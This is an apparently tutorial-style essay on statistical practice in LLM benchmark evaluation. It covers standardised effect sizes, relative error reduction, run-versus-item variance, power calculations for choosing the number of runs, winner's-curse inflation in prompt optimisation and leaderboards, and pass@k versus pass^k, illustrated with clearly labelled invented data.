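For most benchmark comparisons, a standardised effect size is worth reporting only as a supplement to the difference in points and its confidence interval. When graders mark each item right or wrong, an item-level d adds no information, because readers can calculate it from the two average scores. Psychologists and sport scientists have long argued about standardising, but only some of their arguments apply to benchmarks.

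### The case for standardising

A p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two methods were equally good. It depends on the amount of data as well as the gap, so it doesn't show how large the gap is. In the invented data, a t-test on method B's 3-point lead gives p = 0.017 with five runs each. With 20 runs each and the same means and SDs, p would be below one in a million, but the run-level d would still be 1.90. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), a study of errors by LLMs that seem to know the right answer, reports d alongside p-values for this reason.

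Standardising also puts results from different scales into one unit. *Has the Time Come to Stop Using the "Standardised Mean Difference"?* (Cuijpers, 2021) traces this idea to a 1976 speech by Gene Glass, who also introduced meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many studies. Glass proposed expressing every result in SDs and averaging them, giving larger samples more weight. Benchmarks seem to need something similar, since 3 points on a school mathematics test are hardly the same achievement as 3 points on a set of research problems.

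Effect sizes remain "largely unexplored" in natural language processing, according to Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*. They trained a small language model to spot distorted thinking in messages to therapists, using either human labels or labels that GPT-4 models had assigned consistently over five runs. The two sets of labels had different frequencies, so the F1 scores weren't comparable. Their solution was Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a model has progressed from random guessing to perfection:

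$$\kappa=\frac{F1_{\text{model}}-F1_{\text{random}}}{1-F1_{\text{random}}}.$$

Correcting for chance can reverse a ranking. In one comparison, the model scored 0.809 with GPT-4o's labels and 0.813 with human labels. The results imply that random guessing would have scored about 0.57 and 0.64, so the kappas are 0.551 and 0.475, which puts GPT-4o's labels ahead.

Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance but not for other differences in difficulty. The LLM's labels may be easier to predict without being more accurate. When three experts reviewed 101 messages on which the two sets of labels disagreed, their choices split almost evenly between the two sets.

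### Objections from psychology and sport science

The statistician John Tukey objected to standardising in 1969. He said that "only bad reasons seem to come to mind" for interpreting data with correlation coefficients, which are standardised, instead of regression coefficients in the original units, as quoted in *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* (Caldwell and Vigotsky, 2020). Caldwell and Vigotsky conclude that standardising doesn't by itself make comparisons meaningful. They also cite a critique from epidemiology that standardised results largely reflect the sample's variance, which depends heavily on the study's design.

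In an example from Cuijpers, one trial admits patients with a narrow range of severity and another admits a broad range. Both could find the same improvement in points but report very different effect sizes, because scores in the first trial are less spread out.

Cuijpers's main complaint about standardised effect sizes is that patients and many clinicians can't understand them. One meta-analysis put the effect of psychotherapy for depression at g = 0.72. In another, symptoms fell by half or more in 41% of patients who received therapy and 17% of those in usual care. The percentages show that most patients did not respond, which is easy to miss when the effect is described only as "large". Cuijpers would keep the effect size but report proportions with it.

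In *A tutorial for calculating field-specific effect size distributions*, Glaser, Kang and colleagues (2026) prefer to compare a result with others from the same field instead of using Cohen's arbitrary labels. For 182 effects from trials of the hormone oxytocin, the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 0.06, 0.23 and 0.50, well below Cohen's thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for small, medium and large effects. Even these percentiles may be too high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be published.

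LLM papers use effect-size labels such as "very large" loosely. Dwivedi and Soni call any d above 1.2 very large, while *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* sets the threshold at 1.5. Dwivedi and Soni also report d values of 1.70 and 2.14, which are questionable. Both are very large on their scale, yet they call the same gains modest.

*Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) had only average scores on 1-to-5 scales, with no SDs, so it divides each change by 4, the range of the scale. It calls values of about 0.25 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 or more large, which are nearly the same cut-offs as Cohen's. A change of one point is therefore small. If the scores had an SD of one point, the same change would have a d of 1.0, which is large by Cohen's cut-offs.

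### Which arguments apply to benchmarks?

Benchmarks have less need for a common unit, because accuracy is already easy to interpret. A score of 74% means that a method answered 74% of the questions correctly, which is the kind of plain proportion Cuijpers asks for. Medical researchers also use the number needed to treat, which is 1 divided by the difference between two proportions. For B against A this is 1/0.03, or about 33, so switching to B gives one more correct answer for about every 33 questions.

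Some benchmark scores, like questionnaire scores, have no natural unit. If an LLM judge rates essays from 1 to 10, a difference of half a point has no obvious meaning, but readers can compare it with the spread of ratings between essays.

Caldwell and Vigotsky list independence from sample size among the arguments for d. This holds only partly for run-level d, which barely changes with more runs but increases with more benchmark items. A meta-analysis of run-level d values would therefore partly reflect how many items each benchmark has.

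Item-level d avoids that problem, but its possible values depend on where the means fall on the scale. Fünderich, Beinhauer and Renkewitz (2025), in *Under my umbrella*, show that the possible SDs on a bounded scale depend on the mean, because scores cannot vary much when their mean is near either end. By their formulas, a half-point difference on a seven-point scale has a d of at least 0.17 in the middle and at least 0.43 at the top.

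With right-or-wrong scoring, the mean determines the SD, so item-level d behaves much like Cohen's h. A gain from 50% to 53% has a d of 0.06, while a gain from 95% to 98% has a d of 0.16. An analyst pooling these results would see identical effects in percentage points but a nearly threefold difference in d that needs explaining. Either scale could be reasonable, since fixing three of the last five errors may well be harder than fixing three of 50. But analysts should choose the scale deliberately rather than use d by default.

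Pooling d also assumes that different scales are linear transformations of each other, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are. Cuijpers notes that this may not hold for clinical questionnaires. It is even less likely to hold for benchmarks of different difficulty. A method that scores 99% on an easy benchmark can gain at most one percentage point there, however much it improves on a hard one.

One advantage of a standardised effect size is that it can stay the same when a benchmark's mix of items changes, whereas a gap in accuracy has a clear meaning only for a particular mix. Suppose A and B both solve the same 50 of the 100 items in every run, and the benchmark's makers remove those items as too easy. A now averages 21 out of 50 and B 24, so B's lead doubles from 3 percentage points to 6, although neither method has changed. The SD of the run scores also doubles, so the run-level d stays at 1.90.

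### Differences in points and in errors

The simplest alternative to d is the raw difference with its confidence interval. For B's 3-point lead, the intervals calculated earlier were 0.7 to 5.3 points on these 100 items and, assuming a correlation of 0.95, −0.3 to 6.3 points on new items. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* advises reporting the absolute difference first, then the relative difference, the interval, the conditions under which the result holds, and last the significance test. It treats d as a supplement, mainly for comparing studies.

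Relative error reduction is the share of A's errors that B eliminates, on balance. With $e$ for the error rate,

$$\frac{e_A-e_B}{e_A}=\frac{29-26}{29}=10.3\%.$$

The 95% interval for these items is about 2% to 18%. The same gain is a 4.2% increase in accuracy (3/71), so a paper that reports a relative improvement must state what it is relative to.

This measure has the same form as Sharma and colleagues' kappa, with method A in place of random guessing, and it needs no separate correction for guessing. If the items were four-option multiple-choice questions, random guessing would score 25%, and the accuracy-based kappas would be 0.613 for A and 0.653 for B. B would still remove 10.3% of A's remaining distance to a perfect score.

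Relative error reduction becomes unstable near 100% accuracy, where one more correct answer, a rise from 98 to 99 out of 100, halves the errors. Faulty answer keys can also distort it. If 20 of the 100 items had keys that marked every correct answer wrong, A's 29 recorded errors might include only nine real ones and B's 26 only six, making the real reduction a third instead of a tenth.

### The chance that one run beats another

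Vargha and Delaney (2000), in *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics*, proposed a measure that compares every score in one group with every score in the other. They called it A, which has nothing to do with method A:

$$\hat{A}=\frac{\#(x_B>x_A)+0.5\,\#(x_B=x_A)}{n_A n_B}.$$

The symbol # means "the number of pairs in which". For the invented data, the formula gives the 92% from the earlier comparison of runs, which had 22 wins for B, two ties and one loss.

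*Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator* (Ruscio and Gera, 2013) recommends this measure because it is easy to understand, resists outliers and doesn't assume bell-shaped data. In the paper's example, a randomly chosen American man has a 92% chance of being taller than a randomly chosen American woman, which corresponds to a d of 2.00. A run of B therefore beats a run of A about as often as a man is taller than a woman. With only five runs of each method, the estimate is rough, and converting the 95% interval for the run-level d gives a range of 58% to 99%.

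Cliff's delta, $2\hat{A}-1$, puts the same measure on a scale from −1 to 1 and equals 0.84 here. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for repeatedly asking LLMs to recommend brands, uses it because the counts are skewed and contain many zeros, which makes d on the raw counts misleading. For single right-or-wrong answers from separately drawn items, Cliff's delta equals the difference in accuracy. B is right and A wrong in 0.74 × 0.29 of pairs, A is right and B wrong in 0.71 × 0.26, and the difference is 0.03.

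Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, turned a similar probability into a rule for comparing training methods. The researcher trains both methods on each of $k$ random splits of the data and counts the share of splits on which the new method wins outright:

$$P(B>A)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[x_{B,i}>x_{A,i}].$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the new method wins and 0 otherwise. The new method counts as better if the confidence interval for its probability of winning has a lower end above 0.5 and an upper end above 0.75.

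In simulations based on five deep-learning tasks, with 50 splits, this rule wrongly declared an improvement about 5% of the time and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs wrongly declared an improvement about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful ones. Requiring the average gap to exceed a typical published improvement, about two SDs, rarely led to wrongly declared improvements but missed about 90% of meaningful ones.

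The rule suits the invented data poorly, because the runs of A and B share no splits or seeds by which to pair them. B wins all five pairs if the runs are paired in the order listed, but another pairing gives three wins and two ties, a win rate of 60%. Even five wins out of five would be weak evidence, since an exact 95% interval for the probability that B wins runs from 48% to 100%. The bootstrap, which Bouthillier and colleagues use, would give an interval of 100% to 100%, because every resample of five wins contains only wins.

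Bouthillier and colleagues say their framework doesn't apply to models that the evaluator can't train, such as those available only through a company's API. They assume that only the test data can vary then. But an LLM's answers also vary between runs, so an evaluator can still calculate the probability that one method outperforms another. On a fixed set of items, that probability reflects only run-to-run variation.

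### Tiny gains can score near the maximum

Run-based probabilities share a weakness with run-level d. If run scores are bell-shaped and both methods have the same SD, the chance that a run of B beats a run of A is

$$P(x_B>x_A)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution.

On 10,000 items like those in the invented data, the SD of a run score would be 0.16 points. A lead of 0.3 points would then give a probability of 91%, the same as a 3-point lead on 100 items. Leads of one point and 20 points would both give more than 99.99%. A lead of about 0.15 points would be enough to reach the 0.75 threshold.

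In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that their version, which averages the probability over many tasks, has this limitation because it can't distinguish a method that improves every task by 1% from one that improves every task by 100%.

### The interquartile mean

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, for experiments with a few runs on each of many tasks. The analyst pools the scores from all tasks and runs, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With $N$ scores in ascending order and $g$ equal to $N/4$ rounded down,

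$$\text{IQM}=\frac{1}{N-2g}\sum_{i=g+1}^{N-g}x_{(i)}.$$

Agarwal and colleagues tested the interquartile mean on Atari video games, where a few extreme scores can dominate the mean. On one game, some methods beat random play by more than 50 times as much as a human player did. The median resists such outliers, but it can stay the same even if a method scores zero on nearly half the games. It also varies a lot from one set of runs to another. Most researchers had used three or five runs on a benchmark of 26 games, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated that reliable medians would take 50 to 100. The interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median for the same number of runs. Reinforcement learning researchers still use it, for example in *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

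In the invented data, the interquartile mean drops the best and worst run of each method and gives 71 for A and 74 for B, the same as the ordinary means. Percentages on a single benchmark can't produce outliers as extreme as those on Atari, so trimming helps less. It can also hide important failures. If four of five training runs reach 84.5% and one collapses to 47%, the mean is 77% but the interquartile mean is 84.5%. Someone who trains the model once would still have roughly a one-in-five chance of getting the bad result.

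The interquartile mean distorts accuracy when applied to single answers. If a run has 71 right answers and 29 wrong ones, it drops 25 of each, leaving 46 right and 4 wrong, or 92%. With 75 or more right answers, the result is 100%.

### What each measure is suited to

The table shows how B's lead changes under each measure when the benchmark changes but the two methods don't.

| Measure | Original 100 items | Without 50 items both always solve | Without 20 items neither ever solves | 400 items of the same kind |
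|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 3 | 6 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Relative error reduction | 10% | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| Item-level d | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Run-level d | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Chance that a run of B beats a run of A | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |

The difference in points, with its interval, suits the main result on a single benchmark. It shows how many more tasks the new method would solve, which a buyer can weigh against the extra cost. Relative error reduction is more informative when scores are high and mistakes have serious consequences, provided that the answer keys are accurate and enough errors remain for a reliable estimate.

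A run-based probability suits someone who will train or run each method once and wants to know which is likely to score higher on the whole benchmark. Bouthillier and colleagues' rule is designed for comparing training methods that researchers can rerun many times on shared data splits. The interquartile mean is best when there are many tasks with widely varying scores and only a few runs of each.

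Item-level d is most useful for ratings in arbitrary units, such as an LLM judge's marks out of 10, and for pooling studies that used different rating scales. Run-level d is most useful for choosing the number of runs before an experiment, because that choice depends on how large the gap is relative to the noise.

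## How many runs does a comparison need?

The number of runs needed depends mainly on how large the gain is relative to the spread between runs. On a coding benchmark with 500 tasks, three runs per method are typically enough to detect a 5-point gain, but a 1-point gain requires nearly 40. These figures are for claims about the benchmark's own tasks. For claims about new tasks, the number of tasks in the benchmark is often a greater limitation than the number of runs.

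### How well do a few runs measure the spread?

To plan a comparison, a researcher needs to know the SD between runs, and a few runs give a poor estimate of it. If run scores are bell-shaped and $R$ runs have an observed SD of $s$, the 95% interval for the true SD is

$$s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{R-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}.$$

The two $\chi^2$ values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $R-1$ degrees of freedom, which describes how much a sum of squared deviations varies by chance.

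| Runs | True SD as a multiple of the observed SD | True SD if the observed SD is 1.58 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 0.8 to 9.9 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 | 1.3 to 2.1 |

A very noisy method can look steady if three runs happen to give similar scores. *ReasonBENCH* (2025), a study of how stable LLM reasoning methods are, uses 30 runs per configuration, partly for this reason. It calculates that nine runs are needed for an 80% chance of showing that a standard deviation is above 2.1 points when its true value is 4 points.

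Results on single items can give a much better estimate of the run-to-run SD. Wang warns that the SD of a few run scores can be quite inaccurate and uses question-level data to improve the estimate. If, as before, all of method A's noise comes from ten items that it solves half the time, an SD calculated from five run totals would typically be off by about a third. Estimating each item's variance from its five attempts, adding up the variances and taking the square root would give an SD that is typically off by only about 5%. This works only if items vary independently within a run.

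### From the spread to a number of runs

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If two methods have the same SD, $\sigma$, and $R$ runs each, the gap between their averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/R}$. An observed gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would give only 50% power, because the observed gap falls short of the true one half the time. Reaching 80% takes another 0.84 standard errors:

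$$\Delta=(1.96+0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{R}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad R=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{16}{d^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the true gap and $d=\Delta/\sigma$ is the run-level d. Halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

Bjarnason and colleagues applied this formula to SWE-bench Verified, using the lowest, median and highest SDs from their agent experiments. The table shows how many runs they calculated each method needs. The numbers in brackets are for a t-test, which estimates the SD from the same runs.

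| True gain | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 (9) | 36 (37) | 51 (52) |
| 2 points | 2 (4) | 9 (10) | 13 (14) |
| 5 points | 1 (2) | 2 (3) | 3 (4) |
| 10 points | 1 (2) | 1 (2) | 1 (3) |

At the median SD, raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number of runs needed to detect a 2-point gain from 9 to 15.

The table's entries of one or two runs hold only if the SD is already known, as Bjarnason and colleagues' derivation assumes. One run per method gives no information about spread, and two give so little that a t-test requires a gap of 4.3 estimated standard errors instead of 1.96. With that test, the table's two runs for a 5-point gain at an SD of 1.5 would give about 45% power instead of 80%. A team could justify one or two runs by citing an SD measured on the same benchmark with a similar method.

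The correction matters much less for larger samples. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) compares both calculations for a study in which LLMs revised the software that lets them act as agents. For gains of 10, 5 and 3 points, the simple formula gives sample sizes of 12, 45 and 124 independent chains of revisions, and the more exact formula gives 14, 47 and 126.

A bigger problem is the uncertainty in $\sigma$, because the formula squares it. In the invented data, method B leads by 3 points and method A has an observed SD of 1.58 points, so the formula gives 5 runs per method. The interval for A's true SD runs from 0.9 points, which would give 2 runs, to 4.5 points, which would give 36. A researcher with no earlier runs can use the ceiling $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ as a cautious value for $\sigma$, as long as items vary independently. For 500 tasks and a score near 50%, the formula then gives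 20 runs per method for a 2-point gain.

Comparisons on a single task can need even more runs, because the scores aren't averaged over many items. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of a coding agent with a model 52 times each on the task of improving a program that predicts flight delays. With three runs of each agent, the weaker of two agents using the same model came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. By the rule of $16/d^2$, telling two agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

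Even those numbers may be too low. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that they picked the widest gaps after seeing the data, which makes the gaps look larger than they probably are. They advise planning a study around the smallest difference that would change a decision.

### Why significant results from few runs are too large

When only a large observed gap can reach significance, the significant results tend to be overestimates. In a t-test with $R$ runs per method, the observed run-level d must exceed the critical value of t times $\sqrt{2/R}$ to be significant. This threshold is 2.27 with three runs, 1.46 with five and 0.94 with ten.

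Suppose the true gain is 1 point and the SD is 1.5, so the true d is 0.67. A study with three runs per method would find a significant gain only about 9% of the time. In those cases, the observed gain would average about 2.7 points, and the observed d would be at least 2.27. If journals and readers pay attention only to significant results, the gains they see will average nearly three times the true one. With 37 runs per method, which gives 80% power, significant results overestimate the gain by only about an eighth on average.

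A significant result from three runs can still be good evidence that a gain exists, if gains of that size are plausible. But it doesn't reliably show how large the gain is, and a replication planned around the published figure will probably have too few runs.

### Picking the best run or the best variant

Picking a result because its score is high causes a similar overestimate, even without a significance test. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five is on average 1.16 SDs above the true mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 SDs above it. In the invented data, B's average is 3 points higher than A's, but comparing B's best run (76) with A's average (71) gives a lead of 5 points.

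Trying many variants of a method has the same effect. Suppose a team tests ten prompts whose true scores have an SD of 1 point, and run noise has an SD of 1.58 points. The measured scores then have an SD of $\sqrt{1+2.5}=1.87$ points, and true differences account for only about 29% of their variance. On average, the winning prompt's measured score is 2.9 points above the group mean, but its true score is only 0.8 points above it. With five runs of every prompt, the team would, on average, choose a better prompt and overestimate it less, with a measured lead of 1.9 points and a true lead of 1.3.

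This is known as the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied it in systems that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its current instruction. The system scored them on a small selection set, which stayed the same in every round, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 items that were not used for selection.

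They fixed the hypotheses for their main study in a written plan before the first run. The study used small Qwen models on three tasks: sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' queries (Banking77) and school mathematics (GSM8K). For the basic keep-if-better rule, they ran eight seeds with selection sets of 16, 64 and 256 items.

With 16 items, the final score on the selection set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on the separate items. With 256 items, it was 1 to 5 points higher. In the 16-item loops on Banking77, the selection-set score rose 12.5 points, while accuracy on the separate items fell 0.6 points, a difference small enough to be chance.

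Better measurement sometimes led to better instructions too. On TREC, the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 selection items to 24.2 with 256. GSM8K showed no clear improvement, and none of the tested setups gained more than 3.1 points. Stricter rules for accepting a new version, which reject real improvements as well as lucky versions, did not help over whole runs. One such rule required the version that won on half the selection set to win again on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below the simple rule, a difference within the noise.

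Prompt-optimisation tools also overestimated their gains. With 16 validation items, the scores GEPA used to choose its prompts implied a gain of 38.8 points on TREC, when the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77 they implied 18.8 points, when the real gain was 1.2. Hu and Tang note that GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, not from these internal scores.

The proposed remedy is to score the starting and final versions on 64 items never used for selection. This used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget, removed the average bias, and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still as large as many real gains. Measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred such items.

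In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much luck inflates the top leaderboard score on 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly drew random subsets of the tasks, found the top scorer on each and measured how far its score on the subset exceeded its score on all the tasks. They then scaled this excess down to estimate it for the full benchmark. The estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

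On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, the estimated inflation was 0.9 points, and subtracting it lowers the leading score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of those times by less than 0.9 points. Increases that small don't show on their own that the new leader is better. Some may still be real improvements, because the previous record was also inflated and part of the inflation cancels. Running the leader again on the same tasks would not remove all of the inflation, since some of it comes from tasks that happen to suit that entry.

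Picking the best of several attempts is still a good way to get a better program, even when there are far too few attempts to show which agent is better. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected programs that broke the rules and kept the best of three attempts, the median result improved. They chose the programs using one set of flights and measured the improvement on another.

### What do published recommendations rest on?

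Recommendations range from two runs to ten or more, largely because the benchmarks and goals differ. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten on small mathematics benchmarks. In their tests, the variance of the average AIME'24 score was extreme with one run, still large with two and much lower by ten. They used three runs on the larger MATH500.

However, ten is not a special number of runs. The variance of an average over $R$ runs falls in proportion to $1/R$, so the curve always drops steeply and then flattens. With the SD of 4.8 points that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B had on AIME'24, ten runs per method give 80% power only for gains of about 6 points or more. Detecting a 2-point gain with the same power would take about 90 runs per method. Ten runs are a sensible minimum for reporting a score on 30 problems, but they are too few for most comparisons between methods.

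Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, suggest adding runs until the result is precise enough. They gave six models 100 simple questions about compass directions and a second set of 5,760, and repeated most tests up to 30 times. Their measure of precision is a 95% prediction interval, the range likely to contain the average that somebody else would get from $R'$ new runs:

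$$\bar{x}\pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac{1}{R}+\frac{1}{R'}}.$$

They set $R'=R$ and stopped when the interval was less than 1 point wide. At default settings on the large set, five of the six models needed four runs or fewer, and GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 11. Models often needed more runs on the small set. GPT-4o needed 21, and two models had not reached the target after 30. At temperature 0 with a fixed seed, models rarely needed more than three runs.

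These models gave one-word answers, so the result may not carry over to long reasoning or agents. The stopping rule can also stop too early, because the observed SD is zero if the first two runs get the same total. Two runs of method A would tie about 18% of the time if its noise came from ten even-odds items. With its true SD of 1.58 points, the interval would not be narrow enough to stop until about 80 runs. Setting a minimum number of runs, or estimating the SD from single items, would avoid most false stops.

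In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) recommend at least two runs, which they consider feasible for small teams, and note that the research group Epoch AI often uses 8 to 16. They tested eight models three times each on 105 mathematics problems. Using two runs removed most of the differences between single-run rankings and the ranking based on all three, but some agreement was guaranteed because the three-run ranking includes the same runs. Two runs are much better than one for detecting that scores vary, but too few to measure how much.

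The number of runs a comparison needs depends on the benchmark. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) recommends that researchers justify their choice, either with a power analysis or by checking that the statistics stop changing as they add runs. A power analysis is safer, because an average can look stable for a while by chance.

### When do more items beat more runs?

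When a claim extends to items outside the benchmark, adding runs reduces only run noise, while adding items also reduces item noise. If more suitable items are available at no extra cost, it is better to use each attempt on a new item than to repeat an old one.

The next table shows what it would take to detect a true 3-point lead on new items with 80% power. It uses the variances from the invented data and a paired comparison with a correlation of 0.95.

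| Runs per method | Items needed | Attempts per method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 590 | 590 |
| 5 | 240 | 1,200 |
| 20 | 180 | 3,500 |
| Unlimited | 155 | – |

With only 100 items, no number of runs would be enough. One run on 590 items takes the fewest attempts.

More runs make sense if the claim is only about the existing items, or if new items are scarce or expensive. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis ran AIME 2025 (30 problems) ten times in late 2025 but ran MMLU-Pro (over 12,000 questions) once. That division of effort is reasonable, but ten attempts at 30 problems are not equivalent to 300 different problems.

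Zhou and colleagues worked out the best balance when new items cost money. Let $c_{\text{item}}$ be the cost of obtaining and checking one item and $c_{\text{run}}$ the cost of one attempt. With $n$ items and $R$ runs, the total cost is $n(c_{\text{item}}+Rc_{\text{run}})$. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest at

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}\cdot\frac{c_{\text{item}}}{c_{\text{run}}}}.$$

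On their LeetCode problems, the run variance was 0.28 times the item variance, so $R^*=0.53\sqrt{c_{\text{item}}/c_{\text{run}}}$. $R^*$ reaches 1 when an item costs 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and a second run becomes worthwhile at a somewhat higher ratio. Five runs are optimal if an item costs about 88 times as much as an attempt. The exact number of runs matters little, especially if it is too high. If items cost a tenth as much as assumed, five runs would make the interval only 9% wider than the best choice.

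This formula is for a single model's score. The same reasoning works for a paired comparison, using the variances and costs of the difference between the two methods. Suppose a new item costs \$20 and an attempt costs \$0.50. The best number of runs is about two for estimating method A's score alone and seven or eight for comparing A with B, because pairing cancels most of the item noise but none of the run noise.

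With a budget of \$2,700, seven runs per method on 100 items would give a standard error of about 1.6 points for the gap. The same budget would give 2.3 points with one run per method on about 129 items, and 1.7 points with 20 runs on about 68 items.

It also matters what is repeated. The smallest average gain that the 27 chains of revisions in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* could detect was about 6.4 to 6.7 points. Unlimited testing of every version might lower that only to 5.9, because much of the variation was between chains. This estimate assumes that every version has a run-to-run SD of 4 points, the value measured for one of them. If the SD were 8, unlimited testing would lower the detectable gain to 2.1.

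### Is it worth the cost?

Cost is the main objection to running more. Detecting a 1-point gain on SWE-bench Verified with 37 runs per method takes 37,000 task attempts. The agents in Bjarnason and colleagues' study averaged about 430,000 tokens per attempt, so the comparison would use about 16 billion tokens. The researchers accept that this is a problem, especially for academic groups like theirs, but argue that decisions based on noise cost more in the long run. They don't estimate those costs, and for a small change to a prompt, the extra runs may well cost more than a wrong decision would.

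Pairing needs no extra runs when both methods have attempted the same items. It makes each run more useful for a claim about new items, and it helps show when to stop. Once the run part of the variance is smaller than the item part, further runs reduce the total only slightly. For the paired comparison of A and B, that point comes after about three runs. In Wang's comparison of two training methods on SWE-bench Verified, it would come after about 36, because run noise was six times as large as item noise. Pairing does not reduce the number of runs needed for a claim about a fixed set of items, where run noise is the only noise.

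Stopping early can also reduce the number of attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing an item or a whole task once the uncertainty is small enough. By default, it measures uncertainty with a 97% Bayesian interval. A fallback rule stops testing when the interval has almost stopped shrinking. In nine tests with a target interval width of 5 points, about 200 items and ten planned attempts at each item, the tool would have skipped 57% to 97% of the attempts. The shortened scores differed from the full ones by 0.6 points on average and 2.2 at most.

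Those errors are acceptable for a general picture of what a model can do, but too large for judging a 1-point gain. The method also requires a random order of items, so that the early ones are not unusually easy or hard. The stopping rule must be based on precision. A researcher who checks for significance after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, will find a false difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

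Looking only for large gains requires the fewest runs. Three or four runs per method are enough to detect a 5-point gain on SWE-bench Verified at the standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, and two or three are enough to detect 10 points. A team with several small improvements could test them together if it expects them to add up to a large one. Such a study will miss useful small gains, so a non-significant result should not count as evidence that a method doesn't work.

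Some differences are too small to justify the runs needed to detect them. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through each of two providers on their 100 questions. The averages were 83.3% and 84.0%. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.013), but less than one question in a hundred would hardly matter to most users choosing between the providers.

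## What does an average score hide?

Two methods can have the same average score and behave very differently. Suppose method C solves the same 50 of 100 items in every run and no others, while method D has an even chance of solving each item. Both average 50%. One run of each would not tell them apart, since D usually solves between 40 and 60 items. Running each method twice would reveal the difference, because C solves those 50 items both times, while D solves only about 25 items both times.

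The better method depends on the use. If a user can retry and recognise a correct answer, D will eventually solve almost every item. If a wrong answer does damage, C is safer because its users can learn which items not to give it.

### At least one success, or success every time

Two measures separate C from D. Pass@k, which appeared earlier as pass@3, is the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts at an item succeeds. Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Both are averages over items:

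$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right],\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i^{\,k}.$$

The table includes method A from the invented data set. As before, we assume that it always solves 66 items, never solves 24, and solves the other 10 half the time.

| | Method A | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (pass@1) | 71% | 50% | 50% |
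| SD of run scores | 1.6 points | 0 | 5 points |
| Pass@5 | 75.7% | 50% | 96.9% |
| Pass^5 | 66.3% | 50% | 3.1% |

The gap between pass@k and pass^k is the expected share of items with both successes and failures in $k$ attempts. For two attempts, the gap equals $2\sigma^2_{\text{run}}$, twice the run-to-run part of the variance. It is 5 points for A and 50 for D.

In practice, $p_i$ is unknown. If item $i$ succeeds in $c_i$ of $m$ attempts, the unbiased estimates for that item are

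$$1-\binom{m-c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\quad\text{for pass@}k,\qquad \binom{c_i}{k}\Big/\binom{m}{k}\quad\text{for pass}^{\wedge}k.$$

These formulas give the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts out of the $m$ that contain at least one success, or only successes. For an item solved in three of five attempts, the estimates for $k=2$ are 0.9 and 0.3, respectively.

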